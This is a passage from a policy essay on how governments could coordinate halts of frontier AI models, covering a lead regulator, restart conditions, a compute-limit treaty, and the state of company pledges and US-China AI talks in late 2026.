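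A lead regulator would decide for all the countries where a developer works. Calder would answer to one set of officials, but the lead would usually go to the home state, and most of the largest developers outside China have American parents. Other governments would be giving the US government a decision it can already largely impose. The lead regulator might also go easy on companies that bring its country jobs and taxes. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the burden. Host states would need to keep the right to stop machines on their own territory.

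Agreed restart conditions would be useful because governments that agree on a halt can still disagree about when it should end. The United States and Norway could name the tests a model must pass, the laboratory that will run them and the number of days it has to report. If the laboratory missed its deadline, each government would have to renew its order publicly or let it lapse. The governments could write most of these terms before any dispute and add only the particular fault later.

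None of these four remedies changes the incentive to keep going while a rival stops. A treaty limiting computing could, because each government would give up its chance of a lead in return for the other doing the same. The treaty would have to apply the limit to the total number of chips used in a training run across all sites, or Calder could keep its Texas and Norway sites each below the limit. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, and negotiators would have to lower the computing limit as training methods improved.

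For a dispute like Calder's, notice, temporary recognition and restart conditions are worth agreeing on now because friendly governments could adopt them without settling how dangerous AI is. Between rivals, only a treaty that each side can verify would remove much of the reason to continue AI development.

### What the talks had produced by December 2026

The companies acted first. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

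These promises were voluntary and did not commit any company to stop when another did. Anthropic went further by pausing training in November, but it acted alone. If its rivals kept to their normal speed, it gave up as much as six weeks of its lead.

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced regular meetings and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain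 Unclear* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help them agree on restart conditions, because each would at least understand the other's results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation of how either side would monitor compliance. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" without giving details. He had told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which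 makes an early treaty on computing limits unlikely.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two governments had announced nothing about halt orders by then. They could start by using the incident channel to tell each other when they halt a frontier model, what the model did, and when they expect to decide whether it can restart.
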